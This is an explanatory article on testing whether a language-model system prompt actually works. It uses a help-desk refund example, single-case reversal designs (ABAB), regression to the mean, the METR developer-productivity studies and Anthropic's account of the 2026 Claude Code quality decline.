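# Testing whether a system prompt works: single-case experiments for people who deploy language models

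## What it means to claim that a prompt works

A large language model takes in text and produces text in reply. A few companies train the leading models, and far more people and firms deploy them, paying for access to a finished model and building it into a help desk, a coding tool or a research assistant. Deployers cannot retrain the model, but they can give it written instructions, usually in the system prompt, a standing text that comes before the user's messages and applies to the whole conversation. Deployers trade system prompts, and many report that a particular sentence made their model more careful or better at its job. Checking such a report takes an experiment, which can be quite small. Behaviour analysts and physicians have long had designs for testing a treatment on one person, and with some changes those designs suit a single deployment.

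### The text and software around a model

The sample request in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, has a one-sentence system prompt: "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python." The system prompt has its own field, separate from the messages, where a user asks how to sort a list of dictionaries. The model uses both to produce its reply. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary for people who build with models, a model on its own has no memory between calls, so the deployer's software has to send the system prompt with every request.

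Some deployers put a constitution in the system prompt. This is a written statement of values or principles, for instance that the model should admit doubt or should never press a customer to buy. Companies that train models also write such documents and train their models to follow them. Pasting a constitution into a prompt has a weaker effect, because it doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, and the principles apply only to requests that include them. The model also has to follow instructions from people other than the deployer. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that covers the company's own specification and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, so a developer's prompt operates within limits that OpenAI has set.

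Coding agents, which read and edit a software project largely by themselves, also take standing instructions for the project from a context file, usually named something like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the engineer Thariq Shihipar advises developers to keep this file short and to use most of it to describe traps in the code that the agent could not work out from the files.

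The scaffold that runs around all this text consists of the tools the model can call, its memory, the rules for retrying after an error, and the loop that calls the model again until the job ends. Sources define the term differently. Hugging Face counts the system prompt as part of the scaffold and calls the loop the harness, but concedes that many people use "harness" for everything except the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "scaffold" and "harness" as synonyms. For testing, it helps to distinguish the prompt from the scaffold, because a team can edit one without changing the other. But nobody ever observes the prompt by itself. Anthropic points out that anyone who tests an agent tests the model and the software around it together.

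The deployer controls the prompt, the context files and the scaffold, and chooses the model. The provider controls the weights and, in consumer apps, part of the prompt. Anthropic adds a system prompt in its Claude apps and publishes the current and past versions. Willison (2026) found two versions for Haiku 4.5, one from 15 October 2025 and an update from 18 January 2026. If a user added a personal instruction that same week in January and then noticed a difference, either change could have caused it.

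### Why the same input gives different outputs

A model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Suppose that partway through a reply to a customer, the model gives "refund" a probability of 0.6 and "check" a probability of 0.3. Ten identical requests are unlikely to all get the same token at that point, and the model continues each reply from the text already written.

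A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, but the same prompt can still produce different outputs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to changes in server load. The provider's machines process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size changes with traffic. This changes the order in which the chips add up long lists of rounded numbers, which can change the total. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ returns 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it returns 0.1. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one is picked, and the rest of the reply then changes too.

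Many deployers can no longer adjust the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, any request to Claude Opus 5 with a non-default temperature returns an error. Anthropic also instructs developers to omit the setting for Claude Fable 5.2.

A model's behaviour on a given task is a rate. It might succeed on one task nine times in ten and on another half the time, and a single run is weak evidence of either rate. Suppose a shop runs a help-desk assistant on a rented model. In hard cases, where a customer presses for a refund that the shop's policy forbids, the assistant promises the refund anyway 30% of the time. The team adds one line to the system prompt: "Quote the policy passage before you promise a refund." Somebody tries three hard cases, gets three correct answers and announces that the line works. But if the line has no effect and each hard case carries the same 30% risk,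 the assistant would still get all three right about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

### The parts of a claim

When the team says "the line works", they mean roughly that adding this exact sentence lowers the share of hard refund conversations in which the assistant makes a forbidden promise, from 30% to some stated lower figure. The claim covers only this version of the model, used with the shop's existing prompt and tools. A full claim includes the text, the behaviour, the comparison, the size of the effect, the model and the kind of work. If any of these is missing, two people can agree that a prompt "works" while believing different things, or disagree when both are right.

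The model matters because the same sentence can help an older model and hinder its successor. Developers used to add instructions telling Claude to check its own work. Claude Opus 5 does so without being told, and Anthropic now tells developers to delete those instructions because they cause needless extra checking. Anthropic gives a similar warning about capitalized commands such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool". Developers wrote these when models used their tools too seldom, but they may make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use tools too often. Anthropic's general rule is that a technique described for a particular model was measured on that model, and that developers should test it before applying it to another.

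Whether a prompt works depends just as much on the kind of work. The system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to set a default of no comments in code. Shihipar explains that older models often wrote incorrect comments, so the rule did some good overall, but it was wrong for users who wanted documentation and for very complex code. An average over all requests would have hidden both exceptions.

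The usual mistake in specifying a behaviour is to name something too vague to count. The shop's team could mean the promise of a refund or the payment, and either can happen without the other. Anthropic gives the example of a travel agent program that ends a conversation with "Your flight has been booked", where the outcome that matters is whether the database holds a reservation. The shop's team should count promises, because customers will hold the shop to them. The team also needs to include customers whom the policy entitles to a refund, because an assistant that never promised anyone a refund would score perfectly on the hard cases.

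Real claims seldom include all of this. In a much-discussed post on a web forum, one writer urged every reader without a personal system prompt to stop reading and write one. The writer argued that a prompt was bound to make the model suit its user at least slightly better, however poorly the model seemed to follow instructions, and that more information in the prompt was generally better. Dozens of people replied with their own prompts, and several said they had never compared the prompt with no prompt or did not know whether it helped.

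Google co-founder Sergey Brin made a bolder claim in a live podcast interview, which The Singju Post's *Transcript of Sergey Brin's Interview at All-In Live from Miami* dates to 20 May 2025. In the recording behind Speak's *Sergey Brin, Google Co-Founder*, he says that "all models tend to do better if you threaten them", not just Google's, and then gives the threat of kidnapping as an example. Researchers have since put threats to a controlled test, but Brin's remark gave them little guidance because he named no task and no measure of "better". He also introduced the kidnapping example with the word "historically", so it is unclear whether he meant current models.

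Shihipar reports that Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on the company's coding evaluations.

| | The forum post | Brin on threats | Anthropic on Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Any personal system prompt | A threat, such as kidnapping | Over 80% of the system prompt, removed |
| Behaviour | Suiting the user | Doing "better" | Scores on coding evaluations |
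| Comparison | No personal prompt (implied) | The same request without a threat (implied) | The longer prompt |
| Size | At least slight | Not given | No measurable loss |
| Model | Language models in general | All models | Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and similar |
| Work | Any | Not given | Coding |

Anthropic's claim is the only one of the three that an outsider could begin to check, but "no measurable loss" depends on how small a loss the evaluations could have measured, and Shihipar does not give that figure. The company's guide for developers is less precise in places. On giving the model a role, Anthropic writes that "even a single sentence makes a difference", but does not say how large the difference is or what it affects.

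The forum thread also contains a dispute that the missing parts may explain. One sceptic granted that system prompts change tone and format, but had found that telling the model to double-check everything, or to reason like some clever person, only made it seem clever. Another user described what that can look like. With a system prompt in place, Claude had begun adding forced criticisms to plainly true statements. After retelling the biblical story of Balaam, it cautioned that the talking donkey was hard to believe, but did not question God, the angel or the prophecy. That prompt changed Claude's behaviour, but whether it "worked" depends on which behaviour its author wanted to change. An enthusiast who cares about tone need not disagree with a sceptic who cares about reasoning.

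### The causal question

To claim that a prompt works is to compare what the deployment does with what it would have done, on the same work, without the text. Because outputs vary, the comparison for any one conversation is between probabilities. For a given hard case, let p(A) be the chance that the help-desk assistant makes a forbidden promise under the old prompt, and p(B) the chance with the new line added. The effect of the line is the average of p(B) − p(A) over the hard cases that the shop actually gets. If the old rate is 30%, the effect is zero when the line does nothing and −30 percentage points when it eliminates these promises.

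A live conversation supplies only one side of that subtraction. The customer who wrote in on Tuesday received a reply from the prompt with the new line, and there is no reply from the old prompt to compare it with. The team needs a substitute for that missing reply. Its memory of last month's conversations is a poor one, because last month's customers asked other things and the provider or a colleague may have changed something else since then.

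Medical trials usually estimate what would have happened without a treatment by giving it to one group of people and withholding it from another. This gives an average effect across patients and requires many of them. A single-case experiment observes the same case with and without the treatment, so the case serves as its own control. Behaviour analysts do this by introducing a treatment, withdrawing it and bringing it back (the ABAB design). Physicians do it by giving one patient two treatments in random order, several times over (the N-of-1 trial). For a deployer, the case is one model version with its prompt, its scaffold and its stream of work, and the experiment switches the text being tested on and off while the rest stays fixed. If the deployer changes models halfway through, the new model is a different case. The result also may not carry over to other deployments, since a line that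 stops false promises at one help desk may do nothing at another where the policy is clearer or the customers are less insistent.

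## What an anecdotal report can and cannot show

In most reports that a prompt worked, someone used the model for a while without the text (A), added the text, used the model some more (B), and thought the second period went better. Behaviour analysts call this an AB comparison. The conditions switch only once, so chance, or anything else that changed around the same time, could have produced the difference. The help-desk team makes an AB comparison when it adds its line about quoting the refund policy and watches what happens next.

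### Chance

Suppose the team now sees five good replies to five hard cases. If the new line does nothing and the failure rate is still 30%, this would happen 17% of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17).

Five good replies are also consistent with a wide range of true failure rates. The upper bound is the rate r at which five good replies in a row would have only a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − r)⁵ = 0.05 gives r = 45%, so by the usual 95% standard, the team can't rule out that the line made the assistant a good deal worse. Longer runs narrow the range. Nine good replies in a row would happen only 4% of the time at the old failure rate, and 29 in a row would bring the upper bound below 10%.

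People seldom test for that long. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) studied how people without AI expertise write instructions for a chatbot. According to a summary on the website Chuniversiteit, most participants declared success after one correct reply, and gave up if the first or second attempt did not produce the behaviour they wanted. At the help desk, a useless line would pass a one-reply test 70% of the time. A good line that cut failures to 10% would fail the test one time in ten, and in those cases the team would discard it.

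Small samples can also produce an apparent decline. In April 2026 BridgeMind, which runs a benchmark for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had dropped from 83.3% accuracy to 68.3%. It called this proof that the model was "nerfed", meaning deliberately weakened. The software researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the earlier run had six tasks and the later one had 30 (VentureBeat, 2026). On the six tasks common to both, the score had fallen by about two points. Calcraft attributed the bigger swing mostly to a single fabricated answer, which no repeat runs had checked.

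### Regression to the mean

People edit a prompt just after it has performed badly. Suppose the help desk gets 20 hard cases a week and has a 30% failure rate. The team should expect six forbidden promises a week, but about one week in 20 will have ten or more by chance. If the team adds its line after a week with ten, the next week's count will be below ten 95% of the time even if the line has no effect. On average the count will be six, so the team will think the line reduced failures by 40%.

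Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who found that tall parents have, on average, children shorter than themselves, while short parents have taller ones. Physicians run into it all the time, because patients often seek help when their symptoms are at their worst, as *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials* notes. The next measurement will then tend to be milder whatever the physician did. Some researchers go further and hold regression to the mean responsible for most of the improvement that people wrongly credit to the placebo effect, according to *Why do ineffective treatments seem helpful?*

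A deployer can easily guard against this by counting forbidden promises over several weeks in which nobody edits anything. If the count already varies between three and ten, a fall from ten to six after an edit is weak evidence that the edit worked.

### Other changes at the same time

A colleague may have uploaded a clearer refund policy on the afternoon the team added its line to the prompt. A sale that brought in many angry customers may have ended that week, or the provider may have changed a default setting without the team noticing. Each of these would lower the number of forbidden promises, and the before-and-after record would look the same as if the new line had caused the drop.

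Deployers also create this problem by changing several things at once. *Correlation versus Causation?*, a review of suspected side effects of the painkiller flupirtine, covers 226 reports of liver and bile-duct problems. In 59 of them the reporter gave no information on other medicines, and in at least 32 of those 59 the patient got better after stopping treatment. These patients had probably been taking other painkillers too and may have stopped taking everything at once, so their recovery doesn't show that flupirtine caused the problems. Similarly, a deployer who adds a twelve-line prompt and sees better replies can't tell which lines helped.

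### Expectation

Hoping that a prompt works can change how a person judges the replies, even though the model itself has no such hope. After an evening spent writing a constitution that asks for candour, someone may read a blunt reply as candid, having read a similar one as rude the week before. They may also start writing clearer questions, which would improve the replies even if the constitution had no effect. Expectations can also make replies seem worse. When users complained in April 2026 that Claude had got worse, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentioned habituation as a possible cause, since people get used to what once seemed magical and start to notice the flaws.

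*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) contains the clearest measurement of how wrong such impressions can be, though it is about AI tools and so bears on prompts only indirectly. The researchers, at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers who had each contributed regularly to a large open-source project, for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to be done with AI allowed or not allowed. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their times for 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

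The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts were further off than the developers, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

These developers could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. But they did each task only one way, with or without AI, and misjudged how that compared with doing it the other way. A deployer who says that a prompt helped is making the same kind of judgement.

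Even as evidence about tools, the study is limited. It had only 16 participants, who worked on mature code they knew very well, and Becker and colleagues warn against generalising to other settings. It also doesn't measure how wrong people are about prompts, since judging a batch of replies is a different task from judging weeks of one's own work. But if people can use a tool for dozens of hours and still be wrong about whether it helps or hinders them, a feeling that replies have improved over the past few days deserves little weight.

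Later data suggest that the slowdown has ended. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that the ten developers who had returned from the first study took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The estimate for the 47 new recruits was 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. By July, one METR researcher, Kwa (2026), was arguing that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, based on the amount of code its staff merge. Others at METR disagree with that analysis.

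Self-reports have stayed high. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the value of their work with AI were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times the value without it, depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group, possibly because they remembered the 2025 result. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could inspect public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

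### Selective reporting

Suppose 100 deployers each add the same useless line to their system prompts and try five hard cases. At a 30% failure rate, about 17 of them will see five good replies. Most of the others will have no success to post about, so a forum reader finds 17 apparently independent confirmations and can't tell how many people tried the line.

The same filter applies on a smaller scale when one person tries a prompt ten times and posts the best screenshot. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) warns that one success is not strong evidence that a model can do a task in general, especially if someone picked the example for a demonstration. Popular prompts then spread by copying. Branwen, in *Some 2025 LLM System Prompts*, describes the usual way of writing a prompt as throwing in "random nice-sounding things cargo-culted from other peoples' prompts" and praying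 that it works. If 50 people copied a sentence just because it was in someone else's prompt, its popularity adds almost no evidence beyond the original anecdote.

### Effects too large to need a trial

Some anecdotes are good evidence even without a control group. *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues, 2007) describes a child who came to a clinic with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. At a nurse's suggestion, the mother blocked the other nostril and blew into the child's mouth, and the bead came out.

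Glasziou and colleagues measure the strength of such evidence by dividing the rate of improvement during treatment by the rate without it. The "mother's kiss" removed the bead in under ten seconds. If the bead had been stuck for two hours, 720 ten-second periods had passed without a cure. They count the zero cures as half a cure to avoid dividing by zero, which gives (1/1) ÷ (0.5/720) = 1,440. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that a ratio above 10 very probably reflects a real effect, provided that the difference would also arise by chance less than 1% of the time. A hidden cause would have to be implausibly strong to produce a ratio that large. The non-randomised evidence on hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene, which was badly misleading, involved ratios of only about two.

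The rule applies quite well to prompts. Suppose the help-desk assistant has answered 200 customers in English. The team adds "Always answer in French" and the next reply is in French. The ratio is (1/1) ÷ (0.5/200) = 400, so the team doesn't need an experiment to know what caused the change. If the refund line really cut forbidden promises from 30% to 10%, that would be a good result for the shop, but the ratio would be only 3. The rate would have to fall to 3% for the ratio to reach 10.

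How much an outcome varies without the intervention matters as much as the size of the effect. Glasziou and colleagues sort medical conditions by how predictable they are without treatment, from stable ones such as a birthmark, through fluctuating ones such as eczema, to events that may or may not happen, such as a stroke. A model's language and layout are usually stable from one reply to the next, so a single comparison can show whether a prompt changed them. Its error rate on hard cases fluctuates more, as eczema does. This may be why even the sceptic in the forum thread accepted that system prompts change tone and format, while doubting that they improve reasoning.

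The threshold of 10 is a judgement, as Glasziou and colleagues say, and other authorities set lower ones. *Common misunderstandings of evidence-based medicine* reports that reviewers using GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, consider raising the rating of an observational study when the risk at least doubles or halves, and raising it further at a fivefold change. But GRADE reserves these increases for rigorous studies, so they would not apply to a forum post.

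Even a dramatic case doesn't show how often a treatment works. When Glasziou and colleagues looked for more evidence on the mother's kiss, they found one series of patients, in which it had worked for 15 of 19 children. Likewise, one French reply proves that the instruction can work, but it doesn't show how often the assistant will slip back into English.

### Harms that nobody was looking for

A planned test measures what its designers thought to measure. The help-desk team will count forbidden promises, and may never notice that the new line in its system prompt also makes the assistant quote policy to customers who only ask for the opening hours. User complaints can reveal such problems.

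Branwen describes a blogger who complained that the Claude 4 models could not make even the simplest copyediting or grammar suggestions on his posts. Branwen doubted this and found that the blogger had pasted an old system prompt, written for ChatGPT, into Claude, which made it say almost nothing. The blogger had observed the failure accurately but blamed the model for the effect of his own instructions. He had once found the prompt useful and had no reason to suspect that it had become harmful when he moved it to another model.

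The same mix of correct observation and wrong explanation appeared on a much larger scale in the spring of 2026, when Claude Code users complained for weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* eventually traced the complaints to three of the company's own changes.

| Change | In effect, 2026 | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits, somewhat weaker work |
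| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Less text, worse code |

Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Its tests had shown slightly weaker results at medium effort but much shorter waits. The bug came from an attempt to save money. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, but it did so again on every later turn. The model therefore had less and less record of why it had done what it did.

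The first two changes overlapped for nearly two weeks, and they affected different people. Someone who always started fresh sessions would never have encountered the bug. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post that borrows Anthropic's title, mentions having 11 idle sessions open at the time and probably spending more time in old sessions than in new ones. These two kinds of user could have described their experiences honestly and disagreed about whether anything was wrong. Anthropic's API, which other developers use to access the models, was unaffected.

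Some of the complaints were backed by detailed data. On 2 April Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, posted an analysis of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. As VentureBeat reported, Laurenzo argued that the model had begun to reason less, stop early and edit code before researching it. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, thanked Laurenzo but disputed the main conclusion. Cherny said one change cited in the analysis only hid the model's reasoning from view, and pointed to the new effort setting and to another default that Anthropic had changed on 9 February. According to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic's early statements implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame.

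Anthropic had been investigating since early March. At first it could not easily tell the complaints from the normal variation in user feedback, and neither its staff's own use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments helped hide the bug, one by suppressing it in most command-line sessions. Engineers then took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

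The users were right that the product had got worse, but many were wrong about why. The popular theory was that Anthropic had secretly weakened the model to save computing power, which the company denies. Users also disagreed about the size of the decline. One viral post put it at 67%, and the head of a security firm told Forbes that his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality. Anthropic has given no figure for the damage the bug did, so there is no reliable number to compare these with. Laurenzo's analysis dated the decline from February, before any of the three changes, so Anthropic's account does not fully confirm it.

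The incident would also have led some users to credit their prompts for improvements that Anthropic had made. Suppose a user, tired of the forgetfulness, added "Remember why you made each edit" to the project's context file on 6 April. Anthropic restored high effort the next day and fixed the bug three days after that. The user would have seen a clear and lasting improvement within the week, and would have had good reason to recommend the line to others.

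The length limits are the part of the story closest to a deployer's situation, because the cause was a short piece of system prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so Anthropic told it to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and its final responses to 100, unless the task needed more detail. The company tested the instruction for several weeks, found no decline on the evaluations it ran, and released it on 16 April. During the investigation it ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

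Anthropic does not say how many evaluations it ran to get that result, and running more would have made it more likely that one showed a drop by chance. The drop appeared on two models, though, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Anthropic also says that the two-sentence instruction caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, so it might be harmless in a different prompt.

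No individual user could have measured an effect of that size. If the 3% means a fall from, say, 80% of tasks solved to 77%, a tester would need roughly 2,900 tasks under each prompt to have a good chance of detecting it. The complaints gave Anthropic a reason to look again at a change that had passed its tests, but it took an ablation to connect the harm to a particular line. The company credits users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples with making the fixes possible.

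### Stopping and restarting a drug

Drug-safety specialists have long had to work with individual reports, because rare side effects often come to light only after a medicine is on sale. They look at whether the problem went away when the patient stopped the drug (dechallenge) and whether it came back when the patient took the drug again (rechallenge). *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* counts a recurrence on rechallenge among the strongest evidence that a drug caused a reaction. Recovery after stopping is weaker evidence, because some conditions come and go on their own.

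In the flupirtine reports, *Correlation versus Causation?* found 14 patients who had restarted the drug and whose outcome was known. Most had restarted it without medical supervision. The problem returned or got worse in 13 of the 14. These cases are much harder to attribute to another cause than the recoveries among patients who may have stopped several painkillers at once, because the other cause would have had to return at the same time as the drug.

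Restarting a treatment can mislead if the first exposure has not worn off. *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus* describes a patient whose depression returned after they restarted the diabetes drug semaglutide and went back to a higher dose. The two courses were two weeks apart, and the body takes about a week to clear half of the drug, so roughly a quarter was left from the first course. The report therefore treats the recurrence only as supporting evidence.

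Doctors rarely have evidence that a reaction returns when a patient restarts a suspect drug, because restarting it can injure the patient. *Suspected cutaneous adverse drug reactions reported with traditional medicines* examined reports from a World Health Organization database. In 1,836 of them, the skin reaction eased after the patient stopped the medicine, but only ten recorded that it came back when the patient resumed.

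A deployer can usually put a prompt back without risk by running it on saved requests instead of live customers. Branwen's blogger could have removed the old ChatGPT prompt, asked Claude to copyedit the same few posts, then restored the prompt and asked again. If Claude had made suggestions without the prompt but not with it, he would have had good reason to stop blaming the model.

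## Reversal designs: adding, removing and restoring the prompt

The core of the reversal design is taking a prompt out and putting it back, as the blogger could have done with his old ChatGPT instructions. In the usual ABAB form, behaviour analysts measure the same behaviour repeatedly in each of the four phases.

### How ABAB separates an effect from a coincidence

Suppose the help-desk team scores 40 replies to hard cases in each phase, which takes two weeks at 20 hard cases a week. The assistant makes 12 forbidden promises in the first baseline and 4 after the team adds its line about quoting the policy. The count rises to 11 when the team removes the line and falls to 5 when the team restores it.

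Behaviour analysts divide the reasoning into prediction, verification and replication. The prediction, based on the first baseline, is that the next 40 replies will also contain about 12 forbidden promises if nothing changes. With the line added, the count is 4, but the rate might have been about to fall anyway. When the line is removed, the count rises to 11, close to the prediction, which verifies that the old rate would probably have continued without the line. Restoring the line replicates the effect, and the count falls to 5. According to Columbia University's *PC*, a teaching page on the design, if either the return to baseline or the second improvement does not occur, the experimenter has not shown that the treatment controls the behaviour.

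Any rival explanation now has to account for all three changes. If a colleague had uploaded a clearer refund policy on the day the team added its line, that could explain the fall from 12 to 4, but not the rise to 11, because the policy was still in place when the team removed the line. *Single-Case Experimental Designs to Evaluate Novel Technology-Based Health Interventions* gives the example of a programme for quitting smoking that starts just as cigarette prices rise. If researchers withdraw the programme while prices stay high, they can see whether the price was responsible.

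Regular cycles are harder to rule out. If the shop holds a sale every other fortnight, the sales could fall in both A phases and bring in more angry customers each time. Using phases of unequal length or choosing their order at random, as in medical trials, makes such a match less likely.

Now suppose the four counts are 12, 8, 5 and 3. Forbidden promises fell when the team added the line and when they restored it, but also when they removed it. A steady decline with some other cause would produce the same counts even if the line did nothing. Adding up the results by condition would hide this problem. The assistant failed in 17 of 80 replies without the line (21%) and 11 of 80 with it (14%), but each B phase came after an A phase, so any steady improvement made the line look more effective than it was.

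These counts don't prove that the line is useless, because they would look the same if its effect lasted after it was removed. Texas State University's *Single-Subject Research Designs*, a textbook chapter, describes a pupil who keeps studying after the teacher stops rewarding study with attention. The attention may have had a lasting effect, or the pupil's parents may have begun rewarding good grades at about the same time. The line's effect could last in a similar way at the help desk if the scaffold saved replies written under the new line and later showed them to the model as examples.

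The design grew out of laboratory research on behaviour. Texas State traces one of its main rules, the steady state strategy, to Murray Sidman's *Tactics of Scientific Research* (1960). Under this rule, the researcher changes conditions only after the behaviour has become fairly consistent, because the effect of a change is then easier to see. In 1968 Baer, Wolf and Risley published a paper that helped to define applied behaviour analysis. *Clinical Animal Behaviour*, a review of methods for treating problem behaviour in animals, credits them with highlighting reversal and multiple baselines as two ways to show that a treatment works.

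The first volume of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, where that paper appeared, also included a classroom study by Hall, Lund and Jackson that many textbooks use to teach the design. LibreTexts' *Single-Subject Research* describes how they watched six disruptive pupils for 30 minutes a day and recorded every ten seconds whether each was doing schoolwork. One boy, Robbie, spent 25% of the time on schoolwork and much of the rest snapping rubber bands and chatting. The teacher then began to reward schoolwork with a kind word or a pat on the shoulder, and Robbie's share rose to 71%. When the teacher stopped, all six pupils studied less. In Texas State's approximate redrawing of the data, Robbie's study time during this second baseline stayed above its original level, and it was highest after the teacher resumed the rewards. The reversal was therefore incomplete, but every change went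 in the predicted direction.

### The What Works Clearinghouse rules

The What Works Clearinghouse, a US Department of Education programme that reviews research on teaching, has published detailed rules for judging these experiments. A panel of specialists drafted the first set, and *Single-Case Design Technical Documentation* (Kratochwill, Hitchcock and colleagues, 2010) explains it at length. The current set is in version 5.0 of the programme's handbook (What Works Clearinghouse, 2022).

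Both versions require the researcher to decide when the conditions change. Kratochwill and colleagues point out that someone who searches old records for a change that happened for other reasons has little chance of finding out what else was going on at the time. A deployer who compares logs from before and after a provider's update has the same problem, even if the provider later reverses the update. But choosing when to make the change can also bias the result. If the team adds its line straight after its two worst days, regression to the mean will make the line look good. Kratochwill and colleagues want researchers to justify ending a baseline on an outlying point.

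The rules also require at least three attempts to demonstrate the effect, at three different times. ABAB is the shortest reversal design that qualifies, because it changes condition three times, and all three changes have to show the effect. AB, ABA and BAB have too few changes. Kratochwill and colleagues admit that there is "no formal basis" for the number three, which comes from custom in the field, and the 2022 handbook still describes it as a professional convention.

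Each extra demonstration makes coincidence a less likely explanation. Suppose, as a rough figure, that unrelated events would produce a convincing shift in the predicted direction at one in five changes of condition. If the shifts are independent, coincidence would produce two in a row 4% of the time and three in a row 0.8% of the time (0.2³). Two demonstrations might be enough where coincidences are rarer, but three may be too few in a deployment where colleagues edit the scaffold every day.

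| Rule for an ABAB design | 2010 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Phases | At least 4 | At least 4 |
| Data points in the first baseline, for the top rating | 5 | 6 |
| Data points in each later phase, for the top rating | 5 | 5 |
| Data points per phase, for the second rating | 3 | 3 |
| Exceptions to the minimum | Review teams could allow them, for example for severe self-injury | Any phase with 3 or more identical points |
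| Check on baseline trend and on the return to baseline | Reviewers' visual judgement | Visual judgement replaced, for the top rating, by a numerical limit |

The extra point in the first baseline helps reviewers see more clearly what the behaviour was like before anyone intervened. The exception for identical points suits some prompt tests well. For example, if three batches of replies contain no French, a fourth will add very little.

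The numerical limit uses a measure called the nonoverlap of all pairs. The reviewer pairs every point in one set with every point in another and calculates the share of pairs in which the later point is better, counting a tie as half. The reviewer compares the last three points of the first baseline with the earlier ones to check for a trend, and the second baseline with the first to check for reversal. A result above 0.85 means in the first check that the behaviour was already improving, and in the second that it did not go back far enough. In either case, the study loses its top rating. The What Works Clearinghouse calls the 0.85 limit "relatively arbitrary and novel" and says that it should catch only studies with egregious problems.

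An example from Kratochwill and colleagues shows why a trend matters. A pupil leaves her seat 20 times on the first day, 19 on the second and so on down to 11 on the tenth, and a "treatment" begins after the fifth day. Every day of treatment is better than every day of baseline, so a method that measures only overlap would find a strong effect, even though the count was falling by one a day from the start. The 2022 check would detect this trend. The last three baseline counts (18, 17 and 16) are all better than the first two (20 and 19), which gives a score of 1.0.

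The handbook also rejects a study if something else changes whenever the treatment does, for instance if one teacher teaches all the baseline lessons and another teaches all the treatment lessons. A deployer would make the same mistake by running the old prompt on one model version and the new prompt on another, or by having one person score the old prompt's outputs and another score the new prompt's.

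### Reading the graph

Behaviour analysts traditionally judge the result by looking at a graph, a method they call visual analysis. Kratochwill and colleagues list six features to examine. Level is the average within a phase, trend is the slope of the best-fitting line through its points, and variability is how widely the points scatter. Immediacy is the difference between the last three points of one phase and the first three of the next. Overlap is the share of points that fall within the range of the previous phase. Consistency is how closely phases of the same condition resemble each other.

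To apply these to the help desk, the team needs more than one total per phase. Suppose it plots one point for every eight replies, which is about one point every two days, and the successful experiment turns out like this.

| Phase | Forbidden promises in each set of eight replies | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First baseline | 3, 1, 4, 2, 2 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Line added | 1, 0, 2, 0, 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
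| Line removed | 2, 4, 1, 3, 1 | 11 | 2.2 |
| Line restored | 0, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 1.0 |

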